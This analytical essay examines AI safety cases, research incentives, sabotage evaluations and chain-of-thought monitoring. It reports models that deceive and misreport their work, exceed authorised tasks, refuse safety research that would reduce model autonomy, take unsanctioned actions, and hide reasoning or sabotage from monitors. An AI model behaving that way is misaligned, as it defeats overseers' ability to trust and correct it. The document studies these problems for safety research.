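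OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

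Despite competitive pressure, a leading company gave up training time and a planned product because of problems its leaders understood. The pause closely fits Dai's third premise, since OpenAI restarted training once it had repaired the flaws it knew about. Its decision depended on whether the problem looked solved to OpenAI. On 22 October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

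Still, this evidence comes from one company, which delayed for 11 days in one case and withheld a single model in the other. The commercial cost of withholding the model is also unclear, because customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI compared the new model with one it had already released rather than waiting for anyone to solve deception, and Jain described safety decisions as involving a trade-off. Dai's first premise would fit these events better if it were that leaders hold back while a legible problem looks worse than they will tolerate.

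Neither decision is much evidence for or against his second premise, because a company that fails to delay for a danger it has not recognised makes no decision that anyone could report.

### What earlier deployment would cost

Suppose that leaders deploy a system when researchers have solved the legible problems or when competition forces them to, whichever comes first. Researchers are on course to solve those problems in year 6, but competition will force deployment in year 4. If extra work brings the solution forward to year 4, the deployment date stays the same and fewer problems remain open, which is a clear gain. Only work that brings the solution forward further, say to year 3, leaves a year less to work on the illegible problems before deployment. If competition will force a release, as some commenters expect, that is a reason to work on legible problems, at least until they are on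 course to be solved by the forced release date.

The harm from losing a year also depends on how researchers would have used it. If nobody is working on the illegible problems, the year was worth little. Another consideration on Dai's list is that AI risk is highly disjunctive, meaning that many separate problems could each lead to disaster. He suggests that short pauses may therefore be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones. Suppose there are ten such problems and researchers have the same, independent chance of solving each. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% lifts the chance of solving all ten from 0.1% to 0.6%. Raising it from 90% to 100% lifts the chance of solving all ten from 35% to 100%. On this view, losing a few months does little harm unless they would have come near the end of a long pause.

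Another objection concerns the case that prompted Dai's post. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in alignment, but he felt uneasy when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on it. One commenter replied that Dai's model was "far too simplified", because Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to delay a release over a mediocre model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

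The same commenter argued that legibility and tractability tend to rise together, whereas Dai had assumed equal tractability when comparing problems. In practice, a problem often becomes legible when researchers can demonstrate it in an experiment, which is also when they can start testing remedies. The commenter thought the most valuable time for safety work is probably just before AI becomes dangerously capable, but conceded that more people would be working on the same problems by then. If the commenter is right, part of the apparent bias towards legible problems is a reasonable preference for work that can succeed, as in the three-route model when the uncovered route is hard to reduce.

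Work on legible problems can also help solve harder ones. Dai paraphrases the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as arguing that aligning today's models may be a prerequisite for aligning much more powerful ones. Work on a method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, could therefore build knowledge needed for the harder problem. Dai questions how much the harder problem depends on this work, and asks whether some less legible problems would still be better to work on.

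John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, also used RLHF as his example, but he was less worried about unfounded confidence leading to early deployment than about the methods people use on legible problems. He thought these methods often make the illegible problems worse. A common concern about RLHF is that it rewards answers that look good to the rater, which can remove visible faults while leaving hidden ones in place. If Wentworth is right, how a developer solved a legible problem matters more than whether the safety case addresses it.

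Someone posted a Gemini 2.5 Pro summary in the same thread as an example of "wild hallucinations". In it, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo supports Dai, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more fundamental objection. The summary is therefore not evidence of what either man thinks.

### Naming an obscure problem as a hole

Safety-case sketches could also counteract the bias, because a leader can see that a claim lacks evidence without understanding the claim. Buhl and colleagues left a blank where the debate sketch needed evidence about exploration hacking. A board member who has never heard of exploration hacking can still ask why the evidence is missing and what would happen if the claim were false.

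This would be a large benefit by Dai's own standard, since he writes that making an illegible problem highly legible is "almost as good as solving it". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of his post called such work "robustly high value". A sketch that achieved this would be worth writing even if nobody filled the hole. Research that tries and fails to fill a hole can also help. A commenter under the original post pointed out that repeated failures of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) are an argument for more cautious policy.

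Trying to solve a problem can also make it easier for decision-makers to understand. Dai warned that once a problem becomes legible, work on it can turn from useful to harmful if other problems remain illegible, and that researchers should then be ready to move on. One reply was that legibility usually increases gradually, and that trying to solve a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible. For example, if researchers caught a model exploration hacking in an experiment, they would have evidence to show a board.

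But whoever writes a sketch has to notice a problem before naming it. A commenter under Dai's post suggested four reasons why a problem might be illegible: it affects only future systems, it is conceptually difficult, it conflicts with a mistaken assumption, or it is emotionally or politically inconvenient. Sketches are well suited to problems with future systems, since they describe systems that do not exist yet, and breaking an argument into smaller claims should help with conceptual difficulty. They help much less when the writer and reviewers share the mistaken assumption, or when the problem is inconvenient. For example, Dai's list includes the danger that power granted by AI will corrupt the people who hold it, and at an AI company those people might include the safety case's reviewers.

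There is also little evidence so far that identifying a gap in a safety case can delay a system. In the accounts of OpenAI's two decisions, the company acted because of an escape and a set of poor test results, not a gap in a written argument.

Some problems may become legible without anyone's help. One commenter under Dai's post traced the core of Dai's argument to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. On the commenter's reading, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are not yet working on but will care about by the time they are ready to deploy transformative AI. If that is right, he and Dai disagree partly about which problems will become obvious as models improve. The events of 2026 suggest that problems do become obvious when they cause incidents, as weak containment did. Dai's list also includes AI systems manipulating people, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance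 Framework* now covers harmful manipulation, though that does not show that the company would delay a model because of it. Philosophical problems are less likely to cause an incident that anyone recognises in time.

### A hard case: the philosophical competence of AI

Dai's list includes the need for AI systems to be philosophically competent, both to help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic philosophical errors after human-level AI arrives. He considers this problem still largely illegible and therefore neglected. Forethought's *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses the related question of whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

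The problem affects plans to let AI do alignment research. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to design a training method that stops models from manipulating people. The agent has to decide what counts as manipulation rather than persuasion, and no experiment will settle that. If the agent is much worse at such questions than at coding, its method could pass every technical check and still train models to avoid the wrong behaviour.

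Some commenters on Dai's post thought such problems could wait, because people could settle most philosophical questions later if the first very powerful AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. Others thought these questions matter only at very high levels of capability, so people should leave them to aligned AI systems. But delegating philosophy to an AI is safe only if the AI is good at philosophy, which is the point in dispute. Corrigibility also doesn't settle who should correct the AI.

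A reviewer could probably be made to demand an answer to a narrow version of the problem. In a safety case for a research agent, a reviewer could add the defeater that the agent's conclusions rest on a contested philosophical assumption which neither the agent nor its human judges noticed. The developer could respond by asking philosophers to search a sample of the agent's work for such assumptions, and by checking whether its answers change when someone rewords a question. A board could understand the results, which could reveal that the agent was careless or easily led. They would not show that its philosophical answers were correct, because philosophers disagree and there is no answer key.

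The broader demand, for evidence that an AI will avoid catastrophic philosophical errors, is much harder to turn into a requirement. Nobody knows what evidence would be enough, so a reviewer who insisted on it would in effect be refusing approval indefinitely, and leaders with the power to overrule the reviewer would probably do so. Research might not solve this problem. One commenter under Dai's list doubted that an AI's philosophical competence can be improved faster than its general capability, because precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion are central to both. Another thought that AI companies would not accept solutions to the foundations of ethics and philosophy even if handed them "on a plate", and Dai replied that he was very worried about this.

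Dai ends his list with a different approach, which came out of a discussion with forum user Will Petillo. He suggests it may be more effective to persuade decision-makers that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, and that basing deployment decisions only on the problems they can see is very risky. In a safety case, this would be a defeater for the claim that the list of dangers is complete. A reviewer could raise it without knowing any philosophy, by asking who looked for missing dangers, how independent they were of the developer, and what they found. If the answers were poor, the reviewer could still approve a smaller or easily reversed deployment.

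## Whether it favours near-term work and work that is easy to evaluate

Reviewers can weigh only the evidence that exists when they meet. They may have none about a danger they understand well, because no experiment could give an answer before the release date. Safety-case requirements could therefore tilt research towards near-term work, which is useful for the next model, and towards work that is easy to evaluate, which yields a score on existing models. Research can have either property without the other, though critics often treat the two as a single bias.

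Some near-term work is hard to evaluate. For example, a company that plans to let a model help with its safety research needs to know within weeks whether the model would sabotage the work if it were confident that nobody would catch it. But developers run tests to catch bad behaviour, so a model that recognises a test no longer has reason to be confident of that.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the reverse. Researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and measure how well the stronger one performs. They can get a score today with two existing models, but the aim is to prepare for models that outperform their human supervisors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's annual survey of the field, describes the aim as finding better ways to supervise such models than training on human ratings, then tracking whether those methods fail as capabilities increase.

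Whether a safety case favours near-term work that is easy to evaluate depends on the argument it uses. An inability argument for a model due out next month creates demand for such work, because the evidence is a set of capability tests on that model. The debate sketch instead creates demand for an exploration guarantee, which no existing benchmark would provide.

### Cancer trials and the wait for evidence

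Medicine offers the closest measured case of evidence requirements for approval redirecting research. To sell a new cancer drug in the United States, a company must usually show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that patients who take it live longer. This takes more time when patients would have lived longer without the drug. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for a 3-year trial in men whose cancer had spread, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in men with localised cancer.

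Budish and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general by matching the institute's registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival records. They sorted patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, and used each group's five-year survival rate as a stand-in for trial length.

Research was heavily skewed towards patients with little time left. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body and had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Just over 6,000 trials enrolled patients with localised cancer, which had a survival rate of about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and the relationship held when Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients or the years of life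 lost.

This alone does not show that the wait for evidence caused the skew. Early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or patients might be less willing to pay for the drugs. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at cancers where companies could avoid the wait. For leukaemias and lymphomas, the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which are quick measures, such as blood-cell counts, used in place of the outcome that matters, here survival. Among the drugs they examined, 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% for other cancers.

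Blood cancers did not show the skew against patients with good survival prospects. At a given survival rate, they had roughly twice as many trials as other cancers, but the numbers were similar where patients die quickly and a surrogate therefore saves little time. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have attracted extra trials there too. Budish and colleagues roughly estimate from these differences that shortening the wait by a year would raise research investment by 7% to 23%.

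Faster research is also better for society, other things being equal, so a preference for it need not be a mistake. Budish and colleagues looked for a distortion by comparing public and private funders. Where the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly financed trials and about 13% fewer privately financed ones. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, essentially all had public funding. Sponsorship data were missing for about half of the trials, but Budish and colleagues did not expect the gaps to vary with survival. They also traced the history of all six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer and found that every one relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials.

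Budish and colleagues estimated that the long waits led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. The slides for Williams's talk *What inventions are we missing?* (2019) explain the calculation. Budish and colleagues multiplied the difference in survival between blood cancers and other cancers, 1.07 years of life per patient, by the number of people diagnosed that year. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss was worth $89 billion. However, they warn that this figure does not measure the size of the distortion, because it includes the benefit of getting evidence sooner, which even a perfectly patient funder would value.

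### When the quick measure replaces the outcome

The blood-cancer result depends on surrogates that scientists and regulators regard as valid, according to Budish and colleagues' reading of FDA publications. Many other surrogates have a weaker record. In a 2015 research letter, Kim and Prasad examined every FDA cancer drug approval from 2008 to 2012 and searched the literature for evidence on survival. The ASCO Post reports that 36 of the 54 approvals relied on surrogates, such as tumour shrinkage or the time before the disease got worse. After a median of 4.4 years, researchers had shown that 5 of those 36 drugs helped patients live longer. Another 18 had failed to improve survival, and the effect of the other 13 was unknown.

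Only 5 of the 23 drugs with a known result improved survival, though the 13 with unknown results should not be counted as failures, and a drug can improve a patient's life without extending it. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, which covers 2006 to 2023, reports that approving drugs on surrogate measures has become more common since then. The FDA has accepted surrogates with a weak or unclear link to longer or better lives, sometimes for regular approvals that do not require the company to collect further evidence.

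Researchers also changed what they measured. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* reports that survival was the main measure in 49% of randomised cancer trials from 1995 to 2004, but in only 36% from 2005 to 2009. Over the same periods, the share using measures such as the time before a tumour grows rose from 26% to 43%. One would expect this shift if researchers aim for the evidence that regulators accept, although the figures cannot show that the FDA caused it.

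### How far the comparison holds

Alignment researchers face the same kind of wait. Nobody can observe whether a method keeps a highly capable system safe until such a system exists, which may be too late. If reviewers accepted only direct evidence about the system under review, anyone working on a later system would have to wait years before a safety case could use their results.

A safety-case sketch might shorten that wait. A theorist who fills a gap in the debate sketch has a result that a funder can recognise now, much as a leukaemia researcher can report blood counts without waiting for survival data. If scientists respond to incentives as drug companies did, sketches should make long-horizon research more attractive. Critics fear the opposite, and the same evidence about drug companies makes their fear plausible too.

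Filling a gap in a safety case might be a poor guide to whether the eventual system is safe, just as Kim and Prasad found that shrinking a tumour is often a poor guide to survival. Medical researchers can check several years later which patients survived. Alignment researchers have no comparable record of systems that passed a safety argument and later turned out safe or unsafe, so they cannot tell which kinds of intermediate result to trust.

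Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Drug companies usually file patents before running trials, so a long trial shortens the time they can sell the drug without competition. Budish and colleagues could not separate this effect from corporate impatience. Patents probably have little to do with which alignment problems an AI company studies, though competition to release models could make it impatient for other reasons. The FDA can also keep a drug off the market, whereas safety cases for AI remain largely voluntary. And drug companies were the most skewed funders in the cancer data, while governments and charities pay for much of the alignment research that safety-case sketches are meant to guide. Public funders were skewed too, however, and the cancer data do not show how large a bias to expect in alignment.

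### Where alignment researchers put their effort

No study has isolated the effect of safety cases on what alignment researchers work on. The available evidence is a funder's stated priorities, the grants it made and a survey of the field.

The charge that safety-case requirements favour near-term, easily evaluated work does not fit UK AISI's priorities well. When the Alignment Project called for proposals in 2025, it said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. It listed them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, as questions for particular disciplines. A funder that mainly wanted scores on upcoming models would be unlikely to start with theory. UK AISI also favours asymptotic guarantees, which concern what training would achieve with enough resources and so need not give a score on any current model.

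The Alignment Project wrote that many of the alignment questions on its list concern scalable oversight and debate because its teams and collaborators had worked most on those areas. It asked readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance, promised to fill in the other areas later, and invited proposals on unlisted problems. Still, outsiders looking for a well-defined problem will find more of them where the list is most detailed. The teams' familiarity with debate could therefore steer applicants even if the funder has no preference for quick or measurable results.

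The list of areas shows what UK AISI hoped to fund, and the 60 grants are better evidence of what it chose. The grants span so many academic fields that they do not look like a programme devoted to benchmarks, but a grant's field is only a rough guide to whether the work is near-term or easy to evaluate. An economist might prove a theorem about incentives or run a quick experiment on existing models. To measure any bias towards near-term or easily evaluated work, someone would have to classify each grant by when its results could be useful and what would count as success, then compare the awards with the rejected applications.

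A wider review by Arb Research covers the year to 30 November 2025 and organises about 800 links by research agenda. Arb gave evaluations their own section because the subject had become "so massive". For most agendas, it also guessed how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to matter most. Its average case assumes moderate difficulty, while its worst case includes models that seek power and deceive their developers from the start. The table counts the entries in the evaluation and theory sections.

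| Difficulty the work is aimed at | Evaluation entries | Theory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | 4 | 0 |
| Pessimistic case | 3 | 3 |
| Worst case | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

Theory is not far behind evaluation in number of agendas. The evaluation entries also include tests for scheming and self-replication, so work that yields a score can address serious dangers. But the table counts agendas, not people or money, so one entry could be a single theorist and another could involve teams at several companies. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, in some sense, work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Most of them are in the teams that prepare companies' models for release, and this one agenda may well employ more people than all nine theory entries combined.

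Companies have an obvious commercial reason to employ those people, because customers want models that follow instructions. That makes it difficult to blame safety cases for the whole field's lean towards near-term work. Arb Research's reasons for evaluations, such as the need for companies and regulators to know when dangerous capabilities appear, do not depend on safety cases either. It does connect safety cases with asymptotic guarantees, which it describes as a way to strengthen the cases, and with AI control, the research behind control arguments.

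Arb Research admits that its survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that somebody can already write a paper on. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and used public information. If safety cases were driving researchers away from problems that are hard to write about, the survey would probably miss the loss, because it would have missed much of that work already.

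### What a clean test result is worth

UK AISI also runs evaluations, and one shows how much a safety case could gain from research that produces a score for current models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

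The researchers built on Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another. The testing model plays the user and makes up the results when the model under test runs a command or opens a file. The testing model can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach if the other model refuses or says it is in a test. Ordinary Petri conversations often looked fake, so the researchers copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and pretended an AI company was using the assistant internally.

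Each scenario gave the model a research task that it could quietly do badly, such as weakening a model's tendency to protect itself or changing its values. The researchers varied whether the work would affect the model itself or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. A second AI system flagged a few conversations as possible sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of these found only false alarms, and the final count of confirmed cases was zero.

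A count of zero sabotage attempts is convenient for a safety case, but how much it should reassure anyone depends on how likely the tests were to expose a model that would sabotage real work. A developer might start with a 10% suspicion that a model is a saboteur. Assuming a harmless model always passes, a clean result would lower that suspicion to 5.3% if the tests had a 50% chance of exposing a saboteur. If the chance was only 10%, because a saboteur would usually recognise the tests, the suspicion would fall only to 9.1%. The developer would see the same score in both cases and could not tell from it how likely the tests were to expose a saboteur.

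Souly and colleagues tried to measure how often the models suspected a test. Across all the scenarios, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but that may be only because the researchers could not see its reasoning. These figures include passing remarks, and models often went on to treat the situation as real.

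Souly and colleagues then asked the Claude models directly to tell tests from real use. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely distinguish simulated conversations from the institute's own Claude Code sessions. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios. The simulated computer system was convincing, but a request to retrain a model's values was unusual enough to reveal the test. The researchers think this problem may be partly unavoidable, because many of the dangers they test for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably do not yet give to models.

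Souly and colleagues fairly describe their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They say that their tests might miss a model that sabotages only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, and that they tried a limited set of scenarios and did not test other routes to harm. The results also concern particular models, so a developer would need new results for a successor. The simulation method could stay useful for longer, although they expect more capable models to recognise the tests more easily.

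The tests were still worth running, partly because they revealed, without being designed to, that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research. The models objected, for instance, to work that would reduce a model's autonomy. Outside the experiment, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help a researcher format the descriptions of the scenarios. A company that wants models to do much of its safety research needs to know about these refusals, and it probably would not have learned about them from a proof.

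In November 2026, UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* went further on how to interpret such tests. It followed a security incident in July, in which models took unsanctioned actions during the institute's cyber evaluations. The investigators placed several models in similar situations and built a new, fully simulated test. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning shows that it suspects a simulation, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use.

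Evaluation awareness makes bad test results more informative than good ones. A model that misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real may also misbehave in deployment if it wrongly thinks the same there. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Most safety cases need good results, so evaluation awareness weakens the evidence they depend on most.

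A requirement to measure a problem can also prompt research on it. OpenAI asks developers to track evaluation awareness in its September 2026 training guidelines, and a company that follows them needs a way to measure it. Souly and colleagues call the existing methods "nascent". Improving them would be near-term work, but it would not be easy to evaluate, since a model's remarks about testing are only a partial guide to what it has recognised. Here, the demand for reviewable evidence leads researchers to study the hard question of whether that evidence is meaningful.

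### The opposite charge

Some critics think safety cases bias research in the other direction, towards costly methods that promise near-certainty but that companies will not adopt in time. On this view, the field does too little work on cheaper measures that a hurried company would use.

The argument concerns high-assurance safety cases, which would have to show that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very low. One critic, writing in January 2025, took 0.25% over a company's lifetime as a possible limit. The critic considered an AI system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, and supposed that a company builds the first one within four years. The critic gave companies less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance case for it. The reasoning runs as follows:

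1. The company would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers, which is very difficult to achieve in four years.
2. It would have to rule out scheming. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, which the critic thought unlikely, perhaps a 3% chance of scheming would remain.
3. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take another twelvefold reduction, through stronger evidence or through controls that work even on a scheming model.
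4. A company that could not manage this would be unlikely to stop alone, because a pause of many years would end its ability to compete.

The critic therefore concluded that work done purely for a safety case loses much of its value if nobody will wait for the case to succeed. For example, a test that could reassure reviewers is of little use if a bad result would change nobody's plans. Tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, or show which safety technique works best, would still be useful.

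A threshold can also distort the choice between techniques. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and researchers can pursue only one of two techniques. The first is cheap, has a 90% chance of being ready and adopted in time, and would halve the risk, so on average it removes 9 percentage points of risk. The second would bring the risk down to 0.25% but has only a 5% chance of being ready and adopted in time, so on average it removes about 1 point. Only the second could complete a safety case with a limit of 0.25%, so a funder who cared only about finishing the case would choose it. The second technique would need about a 46% chance of being ready and adopted in time to reduce expected risk as much as the first.

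The critic's forecast depends heavily on the four-year deadline and on the absence of strong regulation or agreement between companies. More time would give expensive methods a better chance, and a rule that applied to every company would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly fits the forecast, since it paused training for days, not years. But it also withheld a finished model, and neither decision involved a system as capable as the one in the critic's argument.

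There is less evidence that safety cases have drawn researchers away from cheaper methods. The Alignment Project funds AI control alongside alignment, and says control research looks for practical techniques because current methods cannot guarantee safe behaviour. Arb Research lists UK AISI, Redwood Research and three leading AI companies among those working on control. The critic accepted that an organisation might reasonably use safety cases to direct its own safety work, whatever other companies do.

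The two charges are easier to reconcile when we consider who is asking for the evidence. A company that needs approval for its next model has reason to want a monitor it can install and a test it can finish before the release date. A public funder writing a sketch for a later system can ask for a theorem. The cancer data show a similar division, with public money supporting the longest trials. Budish and colleagues could not tell whether public funders had different aims or were making up for what companies neglected. For UK AISI, that question matters less than whether a company will eventually use the results. A proof about debate reduces risk through the safety case only if a developer trains its models in a way the proof covers, and the developer may have to choose its training method before the proof is finished.

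## When an argument format becomes a fixed research target

Research for a future safety case can take years, and in that time someone may find that the argument rests on a false assumption. Researchers should then repair or abandon the argument, but they may be slow to do so if their grants, careers or company procedures depend on it. A provisional argument format has hardened into a fixed research target if researchers keep working towards it after evidence has weakened the assumption it rests on.

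Standardisation is often useful and need not lead to hardening. Engineers in high-risk industries often draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. A reviewer who knows it can compare cases and spot a missing step. Using it requires no assumptions about how aircraft behave, so no discovery about aircraft could show it to be wrong. But a format based on the claim that a model can't plan sabotage without writing the plan down could fail as soon as someone trains a model that can.

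### From one paper to international reports

An argument format could become a fixed research target in five steps. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues documented the first three for the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues proposed.

1. A paper proposes categories. Clymer and colleagues did this in 2024.
2. An institute reuses them. Researchers at UK AISI built directly on the categories in a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and in a sketch of a control argument.
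3. International reports cite the work. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, and the International AI Safety Report both use Clymer and colleagues' paper to help define safety cases.
4. Funders list the resulting problems. This has happened in part, since UK AISI pays for work on gaps in its debate sketch, but it also funds many other subjects.
5. A rule adopts the format. No law has done so. OpenAI's training guidelines come closest among company policies, but OpenAI organised them around alignment training, containment and monitoring, not Clymer and colleagues' categories.

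A citation is weak evidence that an argument format has become fixed, because an author may cite a paper only for a convenient definition. But Feakins and colleagues give an example of a recommendation that spread with little scrutiny. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers should read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report then cited this recommendation. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases, and the people who first proposed them wanted them to replace safety cases. The authorities may have been wrong, but a reader of the international report would not learn of their objections.

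Templates can also spread mistakes. In UK AISI's cyberattack template, Feakins and colleagues found a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with evidence directly beneath it and no argument for why that evidence is enough. A developer who copied the template would probably copy the omission, and researchers might then produce more of the same evidence instead of working on the missing argument.

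### Flexible arguments and unofficial templates

Clymer and colleagues suggest that safety-case arguments could become "hard standards", or fixed rules. Feakins and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of a safety case. Under a prescriptive rule, a regulator might tell a chemical plant to fit a particular valve. Under goal-setting regulation, the regulator tells the plant to keep risk acceptably low, and the operator argues that its own design does so. UK regulators often require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Safety cases developed under goal-setting regulation because the right argument depends on the system and its setting.

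More broadly, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have narrowed safety cases to a judgement made at deployment. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Clymer and colleagues instead focus on a "deployment window". Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design as well as its test results.

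This difference affects what research developers need for a safety case. If the case begins when the model is finished, the developer mainly needs tests of that model. If it begins earlier, the developer also needs to know how training data, architecture and rewards affect the danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some reason to continue the case after release as well. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

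The charge of narrowing does not apply to everyone. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines the practice as covering decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it. The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also apply before deployment. They include a plan for pausing all affected runs when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report. The comparison with aerospace is also limited, because engine designers understand well how their choices affect safety, while nobody can yet tell from a training recipe whether a model will deceive people. AI developers must therefore rely more on tests of the finished product.

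Templates can also emerge under a flexible regime, even if no one requires them. A developer who has to write an argument will naturally look for one that reviewers have already accepted. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy with placeholders for smaller developers to fill in. METR calls it one possible approach and invites developers to customise it, but a small company with no safety team may change very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and expressed interest in outside oversight. The companies may have copied one another or separately reached similar answers to the same problem.

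Feakins and colleagues still see a use for templates and hope to develop reusable argument patterns for language models. They also think AI could benefit from industry standards like the car industry's fixed safety levels, despite long-standing doubts about such levels. An official standard may be easier to correct than an unofficial template, because an organisation is responsible for revising it.

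### Chain-of-thought monitoring after Astra

Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, can reveal what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and showed that a second model could read the text and flag the problem. Penalising a model for such thoughts did not stop most of the cheating and taught the model to hide its intent. Four months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring this text "a new and fragile opportunity". Its co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI.

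*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out a research agenda for building such safety cases. A developer using its approach would have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and that a monitor can understand the reasoning it does write. The proposed research is meant to support these claims, and includes ways to measure what a model can do without a chain of thought and ways to keep the text readable during training.

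Both claims looked weaker after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. UK AISI's tests suggested that the length of task it could complete this way, measured by how long a human would take, may have grown about tenfold.

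Astra also wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often left them empty. OpenAI found that much, but not all, of the gap closed when it compared longer chains of similar length. In one test, researchers added a hint that changed Astra's answers, and its reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the hint and concealed its influence.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. This was reassuring because a model that cannot control its chain of thought cannot easily use it to mislead a monitor. But Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of such control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

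These results weaken the two claims but do not refute them. The evasion tests show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide useful reasoning inside unrelated text. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra also broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Research had already begun, to some extent, to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was using activation classifiers, which check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble as it produces each piece of text. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was investigating alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring,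 including methods based on internal activity, and that future monitoring need not use the chain of thought.

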